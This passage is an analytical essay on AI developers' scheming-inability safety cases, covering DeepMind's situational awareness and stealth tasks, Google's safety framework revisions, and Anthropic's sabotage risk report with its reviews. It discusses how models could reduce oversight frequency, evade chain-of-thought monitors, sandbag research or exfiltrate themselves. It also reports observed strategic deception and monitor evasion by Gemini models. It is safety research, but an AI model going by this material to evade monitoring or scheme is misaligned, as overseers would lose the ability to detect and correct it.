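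In DeepMind's favour, a scheming model would also have to explore its surroundings without being told to. A model that never explores would be unlikely to find out how people are watching it, even if it could have understood that information. But the tasks measure curiosity during a dull assignment set by someone else. A model pursuing its own goal might have more reason to explore, especially if it expected people to interfere with that goal.

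DeepMind's statement that models did not attempt the change could also describe a model that understood the setting and left it alone, like the well-behaved model in the email filter example. Barrett and colleagues raise this problem. The tests record what a model does, so they cannot distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that is aware and chose not to act.

Restraint is the most plausible explanation for failure where someone might have had a good reason to impose the restriction, as with the word filter, the oversight setting and perhaps the two access tasks. But it is unlikely to explain all the failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one of the access tasks, "Disabled Tool", in 42% of its attempts, so at most three of the six tasks that no model solved are in this group. At least three of the six must have involved a cap, a delay, a faulty tool or a log, where a model has much less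 reason to hold back. A model could be reluctant to change any setting, but then Gemini should not have given itself more tools so often.

A later result was similar. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published in August 2025, reports that an enhanced version of the model performed reasonably on "Disabled Tool", the task about logs and a task called "approved directories". Judging by its name, the last task involves limits on where the agent may work. So some Gemini models would change access settings, at least in a test.

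We can learn more about this from transcripts than from scores, because transcripts show whether a model opened the file and what it wrote afterwards. For Deep Think, DeepMind already sampled transcripts to look for bugs and spurious failures, partly by hand and partly with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found no evidence of invalid experiments. Sorting the failures by where each attempt stopped would take more reading, and it would still depend on the model writing down its reasons. If a model closed the file without comment, it could have missed the limit or decided to leave it alone.

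## 2025: how developers argued from failed tests to safety

DeepMind used the failures on these tasks as evidence in a safety case for models it deploys inside the company. The main claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, meaning that it had goals its developers did not intend.

DeepMind left open how large a harm has to be to count as severe. In a separate paper from April 2025, it described such harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". A self-driving car crash would not qualify, since human drivers regularly have fatal crashes, but a catastrophe that permanently destroyed humanity would. A model doing everyday work for an AI company would probably have to cause harm on that scale indirectly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists three routes that DeepMind considered: sabotaging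 code, for example by putting flaws into important software; sabotaging research, so that scientists draw the wrong conclusions; and sabotaging decisions, by steering people towards bad ones.

### DeepMind's argument, claim by claim

DeepMind supports each claim in the argument in a different way:

1. For the claim that severe harm by scheming requires basic situational awareness, it cites expert opinion, in an essay by Cotra (2022) and a paper by Ngo and colleagues (2024).
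2. For the claim that such harm also requires stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, it compares AI systems with human employees.
3. For the claim that the model lacks at least one of the two, it relies on its test results.

Situational awareness is the easier of the two requirements to accept. To plant a flaw in the company's software, for instance, a model would need to know that someone will run its code and that someone else may read it first.

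The situational awareness tests have to support a stronger claim about inability than the stealth tests do, because the two requirements are set at very different levels. To show that a model is less stealthy than the most skilled humans, testers only have to find it doing clearly worse than those humans would. A difficult task is badly suited to showing that a model lacks even basic situational awareness, because the model could fail the task and still have that basic level.

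The best models passed two of the eleven situational awareness tasks and two of the five stealth tests, in which DeepMind compared the models' performance with that of people. DeepMind said it was confident that the models could not cause severe harm by scheming in real deployments. Barrett and colleagues point out that the safety case's abstract calls the models "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, while its main claim omits "almost certainly".

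### Default oversight

The requirement for exceptional stealth depends on default oversight, the ordinary checks that companies apply to human employees, such as code review and security monitoring. DeepMind expected AI deployments in the medium term to come with comparable checks. It argued that the checks on employees have historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their employers. If such checks work about as well on AI systems, a model would have to be as stealthy as those people to cause severe harm.

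In DeepMind's argument, an AI model is in the position of an employee who wants to slip a flaw into a bank's payment software. A colleague reads every change before it goes live, the system records who made it, and a security team investigates unusual activity. Few people could get the flaw through without anyone tracing it to them.

The comparison depends on how firmly the company responds when it catches someone, as well as on how often it catches them. Suppose the checks catch nine out of ten attempts at sabotage. If the company dismisses an employee the first time they are caught, the chance that any attempt succeeds before then is 10%. If the employee could stay and made 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed is 88%. For an AI model, the equivalent of dismissal would be to withdraw or retrain it everywhere it is running, since deleting one faulty piece of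 work leaves the same model free to try again.

Default oversight has much less effect on how much situational awareness a model needs. If a company let a model change important software without anyone reading the changes, the model would need much less stealth, perhaps no more than it already has. But it would still have to know what it had access to and which changes would do damage. The stealth results would then no longer support DeepMind's argument, which would depend entirely on the situational awareness tasks.

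### The limits DeepMind set on its own argument

DeepMind said it would have to reassess the safety case as models improved and as real deployments departed from its assumptions about default oversight. According to Barrett and colleagues, DeepMind expected the case to cover "immediate successors" of the tested models within four months. The case was published in May 2025, so that period ended in September.

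DeepMind itself also listed reasons the argument might fail. The tasks might be too hard or too specific to reveal basic situational awareness, and DeepMind's elicitation might have been too weak. Others concerned human oversight.

DeepMind judged that the case would hold in the near future despite these doubts, but it did not estimate how likely each of them was. Weak elicitation is a particular concern because it could undermine both the stealth results and the situational awareness results, and having two grounds for the conclusion protects a developer only against mistakes they do not share. Suppose there is a 20% chance that DeepMind is wrong about the model's lack of stealth and a 20% chance that it is wrong about the lack of situational awareness. If the two errors were independent, the chance of both would be 4%. If half of each 20% came from the same weak elicitation, it would be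 about 11%.

DeepMind expected that, as models improved, it would no longer be able to argue that they were incapable of scheming. It planned to rely next on monitoring their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer or act. This plan assumes that a model needs to write out its reasoning to carry out a difficult scheme, and that a person or an automated system reading that reasoning could recognise the scheme.

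### The tests in Google's model card

Google reported the same test results in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), a public document describing the model and its known risks. Google compared the results with two levels of "instrumental reasoning" in its risk framework. A model reaches Level 1 if it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without extra safeguards, Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It reaches Level 2 if Google cannot rule this out even when monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached neither level.

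This conclusion is stronger than it looks when compared with the safety case, because Google defines Level 1 stealth as the ability to get around "basic oversight mechanisms", a much lower bar than matching the most skilled humans. A model could be stealthy enough for Level 1 and still fall far short of the stealth needed for severe harm according to the safety case. Since Gemini had some success in the stealth tests, Google's conclusion about Level 1 depends more on the model's poor results in the situational awareness tasks.

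Google sets alert thresholds so that it can act before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. These thresholds are test results well below that level that trigger further action. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of testing will reach the dangerous level. This assumption is sound only if abilities grow fairly smoothly, so Google also tests again when it sees an exceptional jump in capability.

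Google ran the situational awareness tasks on the experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025, but not on the preview version that followed in May. Because the March version had stayed below the alert threshold on these tasks, Google inferred that the May version was unlikely to reach Level 1. But the March version had crossed the alert threshold for one of the cyber levels, so Google repeated some of the cyberattack tests on the May version, began preparing safeguards sooner and planned to test more often.

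Inferring one model's abilities from another's is reasonable when the models are only weeks apart and the earlier one is far below the threshold. However, the card does not give the threshold for deceptive alignment, so readers cannot tell how far below it the March version was. They also cannot tell how fast scores had been rising, because Google had changed the tests so much since evaluating Gemini 2.0 that it considered the old and new results incomparable. Little published data therefore supported the claim that progress in situational awareness would be gradual.

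It is also unclear whether the safety case influenced the decision to release the model. The card cites the paper that contains the safety case, and Google says its Responsibility and Safety Council made release decisions. Barrett and colleagues examined the card, the framework and the paper but could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in the decision or meant it only as research.

### Version 3 of the Frontier Safety Framework

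Version 3 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, keeps the two levels of instrumental reasoning but describes Google's whole approach to misalignment as exploratory. Google calls the levels "illustrative only" and leaves misalignment off the list of risk areas for which it had worked out specific scenarios, which are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

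The difference shows most clearly in what Google commits itself to.

| | Misuse and AI research | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| The model has not reached a critical level | Google deems the risk acceptable | Google gives no explicit criterion |
| The model has reached a critical level | Google reviews a safety case before it deploys the model | Google may monitor the model's written reasoning in high-stakes internal uses |
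| Protection against theft of the model | Google recommends a security level | Google recommends none |

For misuse and AI research, Google explains that a model below the critical level should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. This brief inability argument settles the question of risk under the framework. For misalignment, failing the situational awareness tasks does not settle that question, because Google has not said what level of risk it would accept. It also has not said what would happen if a model passed the tasks, though it gives monitoring as an example of a possible safeguard.

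Under the framework, Google asks for a safety case once a model has reached a critical level, to show that safeguards have reduced the risk enough. DeepMind made its scheming case at a different stage, arguing that the model was not capable enough to need such safeguards. Yet Google cites the paper containing that case as its example in a footnote.

Google has a firmer rule on misalignment for models that reach a critical level for AI research, meaning they could dramatically speed it up. Whatever such a model scored on the situational awareness tasks, its safety case must consider how likely it is to be misaligned and what would follow if it were. Google must review that case before any large-scale internal deployment, as well as before any external one.

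### Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic took a broader approach in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which it finalised in October. The report assesses "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4, meaning the risk that the model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible. The company's risk policy did not require the report, because Opus 4 had not crossed the policy's threshold for AI research ability. Anthropic described the exercise as practice for obligations that might come later.

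Anthropic makes three general claims about Opus 4:

- It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of work on its own.
- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone asks it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that remain stable from one interaction to the next, although it may misbehave in rare, isolated situations.

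The claims about reliability and concealment are inability arguments, while the claim about goals is an argument from trustworthiness. DeepMind avoids arguing from trustworthiness in its safety case by assuming that the model might be misaligned. Anthropic also uses control arguments, since it relies on monitoring and security. DeepMind needs to show only that the model lacks one ability, but Anthropic considers its general claims insufficient by themselves and also examines nine specific ways the model could help bring about a catastrophe.

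For each of these nine pathways, Anthropic asks how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the misbehaviour would be. The balance between frequency and difficulty varies, as four of the pathways illustrate.

| Pathway | What the model would have to do | Reassurance from its lack of dangerous goals | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, a little at a time | Many simple acts | Strong | Weak |
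| Corrupting the training data of later models | A moderate number of moderately difficult acts | Strong | Moderate |
| Copying itself out of the company and operating independently | A few difficult acts | Moderate | Strong |
| Leaking confidential information to harm the company | A few simple acts | Moderate | Weak |

Evidence about a model's goals is most useful when a pathway requires many harmful acts in unrelated settings, because the model would need a stable goal behind them all. When the acts are difficult, the model is likely to make mistakes that someone notices. Anthropic adds that a few clear sabotage attempts could be enough for the company to withdraw the model from important work, retrain it or watch it much more closely. The comparison between a model and a human employee depends on this kind of response to detection.

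Leaking information takes only a few easy acts. Anthropic considered it the hardest pathway to rule out, though also the furthest from direct catastrophe. In a small test, Opus 4 found documents that appeared to expose serious wrongdoing at a fictional AI company, and it leaked none of them in 110 attempts across 11 scenarios. If the attempts were independent, a model that leaked documents 1% of the time would leak nothing in about a third of such tests. The result is only modest reassurance, because a single leak could be enough to cause harm.

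### Failed sabotage tests

The report's claim about concealment is its closest parallel to DeepMind's stealth results. Part of the evidence comes from tests in which Opus 4 had to do an ordinary job and a harmful hidden one without being caught. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it could not avoid mentioning the hidden job, which made it easy to catch. Anthropic tried different prompts and some fine-tuning, but the model still did not perform competently. In another test, Opus 4 had to deliberately underperform at machine learning research without a monitor noticing, but its work was usually either obviously sabotaged or good.

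Anthropic acknowledged that it was not highly confident in its elicitation and that better prompts might noticeably improve the results. Inadequate elicitation is one of the defeaters on DeepMind's list. But Anthropic could rely less on the test scores because it also had evidence from the model's general unreliability and from its similarity to earlier models, which people had been using for some time. Those models had not tried to carry out complex sabotage without leaving clear signs of it.

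The three claims also support one another. A model that makes frequent mistakes on long tasks is less likely to keep a complicated deception hidden, and a model that is bad at deception is less likely to hide dangerous goals from its testers. This makes the report persuasive for Opus 4, but all three claims could weaken at once for a more reliable model. Anthropic expected models in the relatively near future to be able to subvert many of its alignment tests and safeguards, and it stated conditions that a later model had to meet to fall under the same report. Claude Opus 4.1 met these conditions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released before the report came out, did not.

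### Situational awareness in Anthropic's report

Anthropic discusses situational awareness when considering whether it can trust its own evidence, not as one of its main claims, and its report has no equivalent of DeepMind's eleven tasks. Anthropic had concluded from a wide range of tests, including hundreds of simulated situations, that Opus 4 lacked stable dangerous goals. That conclusion would be unreliable if the model had behaved well only because it recognised the tests.

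Anthropic thought this very unlikely, because Opus 4 would have had to recognise the tests consistently, avoid the bad behaviour in all of them, and never reveal in its written reasoning what it was doing. That seemed too difficult for a model with its record on complex tasks. Anthropic also judged that a misaligned model would need "implausibly strong situational awareness" and complex reasoning to wait for a better moment to act.

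DeepMind uses a model's lack of situational awareness to argue that it could not carry out a harmful scheme, while Anthropic uses it to argue that the model's good behaviour in tests is genuine. The two arguments also concern different kinds of awareness. A model that never thinks to look for a limit on its own output might still recognise an artificial test scenario, so failures on DeepMind's tasks would do little to support Anthropic's conclusion.

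Anthropic has little direct evidence on this point. Opus 4 showed clear signs of knowing that it was being tested in about 5% of its conversations with an automated tester. It was nearly always reacting to an obvious clue, such as how odd it would be for anyone to let a language model take such high-stakes actions, and Anthropic saw no significant change in its behaviour. But the 5% includes only conversations in which the model voiced its suspicion, so any in which it recognised a test without saying so would be counted in the other 95%.

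### METR's review

Anthropic asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the pilot report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. It fully accepted the claim that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks and "mostly" agreed with the claims about concealment and goals. An earlier draft of the review raised six significant issues, three of which remained after Anthropic revised its report.

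Anthropic had argued that any effective plan to hide bad motives would have to form without written reasoning, which it considered very unlikely. METR replied that some misaligned behaviour might be almost instinctive. A driver who sees a speed camera can slow down without planning to, and a model might similarly have learned in training to behave well whenever something looks like a test. Anthropic's claim about concealment covers only complex tasks, and recognising a test may be a simple one. METR therefore thought Anthropic was too confident in ruling out evaluation awareness as an explanation for the good behaviour it saw.

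The review also uncovered a fact that strengthens this objection. Anthropic first told the reviewers that its training had put negligible pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. When they asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, so Opus 4 could have learned to leave out incriminating thoughts. Anthropic then revised parts of the report. A reviewer could not have discovered the problem from the published text alone.

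METR still considered hidden misalignment unlikely, given Opus 4's limited abilities and experience with earlier models. Its conclusions deserve some weight because it saw unredacted material and could question Anthropic, though it managed to interview only one employee before publishing. Anthropic had the right to check the review for confidential information before publication but made no changes. The arrangement continued the following year, when METR (2026) reviewed a full sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

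METR observed that the claim that the model is weak at deception "rests somewhat" on how situationally aware it is, because a more aware model could probably deceive people more strategically. It recommended testing situational awareness directly, for example by checking whether the model can tell a test from real use, ideally after fine-tuning it for that task.

It would be easier to coach a model to tell tests from real use than to coach it for DeepMind's tasks. Testers can ask the model openly which of the two a transcript comes from, and train it on labelled examples, without revealing the answer for any new transcript. If the model still did no better than chance, that would be good evidence that it could not tell them apart. A high score would be harder to interpret, because a model that can make the distinction when asked may never make it unprompted.

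## August 2025 to November 2026: newer models on the same tasks

Google DeepMind kept running its eleven tasks on new models, and the number they solved hardly changed during 2025. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) then described a model that solved three of the tasks almost every time, including the one about how often oversight takes place. In the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google DeepMind could not rule out that its newest model was approaching a level of stealth and situational awareness that would call for extra safeguards.

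In the table, "critical level" means Level 1 of instrumental reasoning in Google's risk framework, and "tracked level" means the category that replaced it in April 2026.

| Date | Model | Result on situational awareness | Alert threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 3 of 11 tasks solved | Not disclosed | Below the critical level |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 11 tasks solved | Not disclosed | Below the critical level |
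| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Almost 100% on three tasks, inconsistent on the others; total not disclosed | Model below it; figure not disclosed | Below the critical level |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | A "significant step up" across the frontier safety areas as a whole | None defined for a tracked level | Google cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the tracked level |

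For more detail on the February tests, Google DeepMind refers readers to its Gemini 3 Pro report, which is three months older than the tests and so cannot contain their scores. After the April 2026 update, DeepMind's web page on the framework still listed Gemini 3 Pro as the only model under its safety reports.

Gemini 3.5 Pro, another large model, would have come between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Argon. Google presented it in May 2026 and planned to release it in June, but then abandoned it, according to *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, a Czech news article from iDNES.cz based on Bloomberg's reporting.

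### Three out of eleven, twice

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved three tasks, one more than the best models of May 2025. Google DeepMind still considered it on par with earlier models and saw no concerning level of situational awareness. Gemini 3 Pro also solved three tasks. It made notable gains on the tasks about logs and approved directories, but Google DeepMind found that it scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on many of the stealth and situational awareness tests.

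Gemini 3 Pro's failures are less likely than earlier models' to be due to clumsy tool use. When the model produced a malformed action, the scaffold returned the error and let it try again, up to five times. DeepMind also automatically checked the transcripts for 12 kinds of failure, including tool problems and error messages from the test environment.

These checks would not catch a model that understands the problem but leaves it alone. In a transcript from the faulty calculator task, Gemini 3 Pro suspected that the tool was broken and considered repairing it. It then reasoned that sticking with the tool is usually better in such environments, because a later check might depend on the tool's odd answers. If the attempt ended there, the score would count as evidence against the model's awareness, even though the model had noticed the fault.

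By November 2025, outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind's own specialists agreed that users might occasionally encounter such deception, but thought it very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. DeepMind based this judgement on the model's low scores on the tasks, but three months later the evidence of failure was much weaker.

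### The tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved three tasks almost every time, those on the output token limit, context size and oversight frequency. According to Google DeepMind, no other model had solved them consistently. The suite contains two context size tasks, and DeepMind does not specify which one it means.

DeepMind tested the model mainly in Deep Think mode, which works on several hypotheses in parallel, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation. But Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also worked this way and did poorly on most of the suite.

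The oversight task matters most for the safety argument because success on it bears on both prerequisites for severe harm. It is evidence that the model has situational awareness, and it also reduces how much stealth the model would need. DeepMind's demanding stealth requirement assumes default oversight, but a model that succeeds can find out how often checks take place and make them rarer.

If a reviewer looks at half of a model's work and recognises all the sabotage in that half, the chance that six acts of sabotage all go undetected is under 2%. If the model gets the reviewer to look at only a tenth of its work, the chance rises to 53%.

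Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the oversight setting nearly every time it had a reason to. Earlier models might have left the setting alone out of restraint, but restraint would not explain a failure by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The change helped it complete an ordinary assignment, so the test did not show that it would reduce its own oversight for a hidden goal. A company can also keep such settings where the model cannot edit them, although a developer who relied on that would be making a control argument.

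### Below the threshold because of inconsistency

DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro remained below the alert threshold because its performance on the other situational awareness tasks was inconsistent.

This conclusion has some support. All three solved tasks involve a setting in a configuration file, so a model could pass them just by learning to look there. A model with broader situational awareness should also find useful information in a log or repair a faulty tool. The conclusion also fits Balesni and colleagues' suggestion that a developer can argue inability as long as a model does not pass more than half of the tasks with high consistency.

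However, an alert threshold is supposed to give early warning, and one would expect a model to succeed inconsistently before it succeeds reliably. On three tasks, models had just gone from inconsistent to reliable success within a single generation, and DeepMind gives no reason why the remaining tasks should take longer.

"Inconsistent" is also ambiguous. The model may have succeeded in some attempts at a task and failed in others, or it may have done well on some tasks and never solved others. The second pattern would be better evidence that the model lacked some ability.

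The result is hard to compare with earlier scores. In August 2025, DeepMind credited Deep Think with solving three tasks and described its performance on three as reasonable, which suggests that a task could count as solved without success in nearly every attempt. By that standard, Gemini 3.1 Pro might have solved at least five tasks if it kept its predecessor's gains on logs and approved directories. If only near-perfect performance counts, the total could still be three, but they would be different tasks from the three that Deep Think handled reasonably well. A simple total would not show this change, and it gives the oversight and calculator tasks equal weight.

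A total also gives a pass and a failure equal weight as evidence. In the earlier invented example of 200 models, a pass multiplied the odds that a model has an ability by 10, while a failure divided them by only 1.9. If the tasks were independent, three passes would multiply the odds by 1,000 and eight failures would divide them by about 170, leaving the odds about six times as high as before the tests. These tasks overlap too much for that exact figure to be meaningful, but three reliable passes can outweigh eight failures as evidence of whether a model has *basic* situational awareness.

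DeepMind could have given a better reason. The critical level requires both enough situational awareness and enough stealth, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well on the stealth tests as Gemini 3 Pro, which had solved one of four. A developer could concede that the model had basic situational awareness and still argue that it was not stealthy enough to reach the critical level, but that argument would depend on the model lacking one ability rather than two.

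Without a published threshold, outsiders also can't tell whether the standard has changed. Google DeepMind's standard for chemical and biological risks, for example, did change. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold in that area, but Gemini 3 Pro did not, because DeepMind had since revised its framework to follow real-world harm more closely. The revision may have been sensible, and DeepMind disclosed it, but readers who saw only the two results could have concluded that the newer model was less capable.

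When scores on its cyberattack tests rose, DeepMind commissioned harder ones. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the old set and none of the 13 in a new, more realistic set. Failing a difficult cyber test is informative because severe cyberattacks are difficult. Harder tests would work less well for basic situational awareness, because a model could fail them and still have it.

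### One success in many runs

A model that succeeds inconsistently can still succeed often enough to matter if a company runs it many times. If each run has a probability *p* of success and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
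| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Google offered Gemini 3.1 Pro in its consumer app, its cloud service and a programming tool, among other places, so the number of real runs presumably far exceeded 1,000. Inconsistency therefore supports only the claim that a model is unlikely to notice and change something about its deployment in any one run, not that it is unable to do so.

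In its cyberattack tests, DeepMind counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. It gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each challenge, compared with 10 to 30 for the main Gemini 2.0 models, because more attempts give a better signal on tasks that a model rarely solves. If DeepMind applied the same rule to the situational awareness tasks, every task that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved even once would count as solved.

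One reason to treat the two areas differently is that a criminal who uses a model to attack a company can keep trying, while a scheming model may get only one chance if the developer withdraws it once caught. The model would then be like the dismissed employee, who had only a 10% chance of success.

This protection is weaker for situational awareness than for sabotage. If a model fails because it never noticed a setting, it has done nothing suspicious for anyone to catch. If 1% of runs succeeded and people caught the model in only 0.1%, the chance of a success before the developer withdrew it would be 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or about 91%. A success may also affect later runs. If the model reduces the frequency of oversight in one run and nobody restores the setting, it will have less oversight in later runs even if it doesn't notice the setting again.

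Inconsistency is more reassuring when a harmful plan needs many separate discoveries in the same run, but less so if the model makes some of them reliably. Suppose a plan needs five discoveries, and the model makes each one 20% of the time. It will make all five in about 0.03% of runs, so the chance of at least one success in 100 runs is about 3%. If the model becomes almost perfect at three of the five, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on three of the eleven tasks, it will make all five in about 4% of runs, and the chance of at least one success in 100 runs rises to about 98%.

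The assumption of independence can make these figures too high. If a model always notices one kind of setting and never another, repeating the second kind a thousand times won't make the model notice it. But real users give a model far more varied prompts and tools than the testers do, and one of these may lead it to notice something it missed in the test.

More computation can also help a model succeed consistently at tasks it would otherwise solve only some of the time. If each line of reasoning has a 30% chance of finding the cause of a problem, a model that follows ten independent lines and recognises the right one will find the cause about 97% of the time. DeepMind does not say whether Deep Think mode had this effect on the three solved tasks.

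### A tracked level for stealth and situational awareness

On 17 April 2026, Google published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework. It introduced "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that may arise before a model reaches a critical level, where the risks are severe. One of the new levels covers stealth and situational awareness.

Its consequences have changed, but its definition is almost identical to that of the old Level 1 of instrumental reasoning. It still depends on whether Google can rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

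| | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability levels | Two exploratory critical levels | One tracked level |
| Model below the level | Google gives no explicit criterion for acceptable risk | Google deems the risk acceptable |
| Model at the level | Google may monitor written reasoning in high-stakes internal uses | Google periodically assesses the remaining risk and adds safeguards if it finds that risk unacceptable |
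| Alert threshold | Yes, but undisclosed | None defined |

For models below the level, Google now makes the same brief inability argument about misalignment that it already made about misuse and AI research. It made this change two months after Gemini 3.1 Pro had weakened the evidence for the argument.

Once a model reaches the tracked level, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model or using it internally for high-risk work, but not before developing it further. The periodic assessments may consider the model's abilities, its tendencies and the defences against it, and must cover high-risk uses inside the company. Google says it might add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It requires safety cases only at critical levels, not at the tracked level.

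Google can accept the remaining risk if it finds that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough (a control argument) or that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would lead to significant harm (a trustworthiness argument). A model that passes all eleven tasks could therefore still be acceptable for release, but Google could not defend the release by arguing that the model is unable to scheme.

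The update also removed the old Level 2, which described a model that might undermine human control even while people monitored its written reasoning. Google can still assess whether a model could get around its safeguards, but the framework no longer specifies a level of stealth and situational awareness at which monitoring written reasoning would stop being enough. Above the tracked level, the remaining critical levels in this part of the framework concern a model's ability to automate or accelerate AI research.

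Google still uses early warning tests to judge how close a model is to a tracked level, but it defines alert thresholds only for critical levels. It has therefore not committed to any test result for stealth and situational awareness that would trigger a closer look.

### What Google claims about Gemini 4 Argon

In the executive summary of its report on Argon, Google says it cannot rule out "the unmitigated model approaching" the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, according to a passage quoted on the blog of AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Google says the same about one critical level for cyberattacks and one for biological threats.

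In November 2025, Google DeepMind said that Gemini 3 Pro lacked the competencies needed for the equivalent level. In the Argon summary, Google does not make that claim, but it does not say that the model has reached the level either. "Approaching" is weaker than the wording in the Gemini 3 Pro report, where DeepMind said it would designate a model as one it "cannot rule out being at" a critical level if the evidence left that possibility open. The finding on Argon is uncertain in two ways, because Google is unsure whether the model is nearing the tracked level, and that level is itself defined by what Google cannot rule out.

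Google relies more on other grounds. It describes a new platform for monitoring AI agents and responding to what they do. Google DeepMind's report also has separate parts on the overall risk of losing control of the model, where it lists key assumptions, and on the model's alignment. If the assessment relies on monitoring and on the model's tendencies, higher scores on the eleven tasks would not by themselves invalidate it, but they would make both grounds more important.

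Some inability claims remain. Google finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research from its models, although they are automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. This finding is relevant to the critical levels for AI research.

According to thezvi's summary of the results, Argon's written reasoning is readable by default, and the model can often defeat monitoring of that reasoning when it has a motive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. Fronsdal and Lindner had earlier seen a similar drop in performance in models that had to act without writing out their reasoning. Monitoring can therefore still protect against harmful plans that are hard for the model to carry out, but it protects less against easy ones, and more plans become easy as models improve.

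Google calls monitoring of written reasoning one of its most effective techniques. It says it avoids training models directly against its monitors because that could teach them to hide what the monitors are meant to detect. In 2025, DeepMind had planned to rely on this monitoring once it could no longer argue that its models were unable to scheme. Argon's success at evading the monitoring suggests that this safeguard also has limits, and Argon's greater awareness of being tested makes all of these results harder to interpret.

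The broader assessment also leaves more to Google's judgement. With a fixed threshold, an outsider who knows the figure can check whether a model has crossed it. In what thezvi calls a "holistic" assessment, the developer runs many tests and then judges the results as a whole. According to thezvi, this works if the company has a strong safety culture and fails completely if it only wants to appear safe. The blogger considers the main developers' practical decisions reasonable so far, but complains that none of them will commit to anything in advance.

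## April 2026: outside reviewers weigh the evidence

Google introduced its tracked level for stealth and situational awareness on 17 April 2026. Later that month, Barrett and colleagues published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which assesses the argument DeepMind had based on the eleven tasks a year earlier. They considered the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their conclusions don't account for the higher scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found the failures to be fair evidence about the behaviour DeepMind had tested, but weak evidence about what a model could do in a real deployment.

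### Six reviewers and a method from engineering

Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, but some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified the intent of its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. METR had much closer contact with Anthropic when it reviewed the pilot report on Claude Opus 4, and both the report and the review were revised several times as a result.

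Barrett and colleagues had so little contact with DeepMind that they had to guess at things it could have told them. For example, DeepMind meant the safety case to cover "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether this meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also had to define severe harm themselves, as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

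The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method from the engineering of safety-critical systems. It counts a safety case as complete only when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The reviewers separated DeepMind's case into claims, evidence and the arguments connecting them, and recorded a doubt, called a defeater, wherever a step did not hold. Two of them checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work.

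The reviewers were not neutral about the method. Bloomfield, one of its two creators, co-wrote the review. Barrett had also worked on *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which recommended techniques like those of Assurance 2.0 and the use of outside "safety-case red-teamers". The team set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to offset the developer's wish to show the opposite. Reviewers with that aim will find faults in almost any safety case, so whether each fault is real matters more than the fact that they found some.

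### Moderate and weak confirmation

Two members of the team weighed the test results. They made the same comparison as in a likelihood ratio, but gave their verdicts on a five-step verbal scale from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation".

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the situational awareness tasks | Moderate confirmation |
| A model that fails the tasks does not have basic situational awareness | Weak confirmation |
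| Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have enough situational awareness to cause severe harm by scheming | Weak confirmation |
| The stealth tasks reflect the ability that real scheming requires | Moderate confirmation |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than people on the stealth tasks | Moderate confirmation |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have the stealth of the most skilled humans | Weak confirmation |

Barrett and colleagues find moderate confirmation that models do not reliably show the tested behaviours, and weak confirmation that they lack the situational awareness that would matter in deployment.

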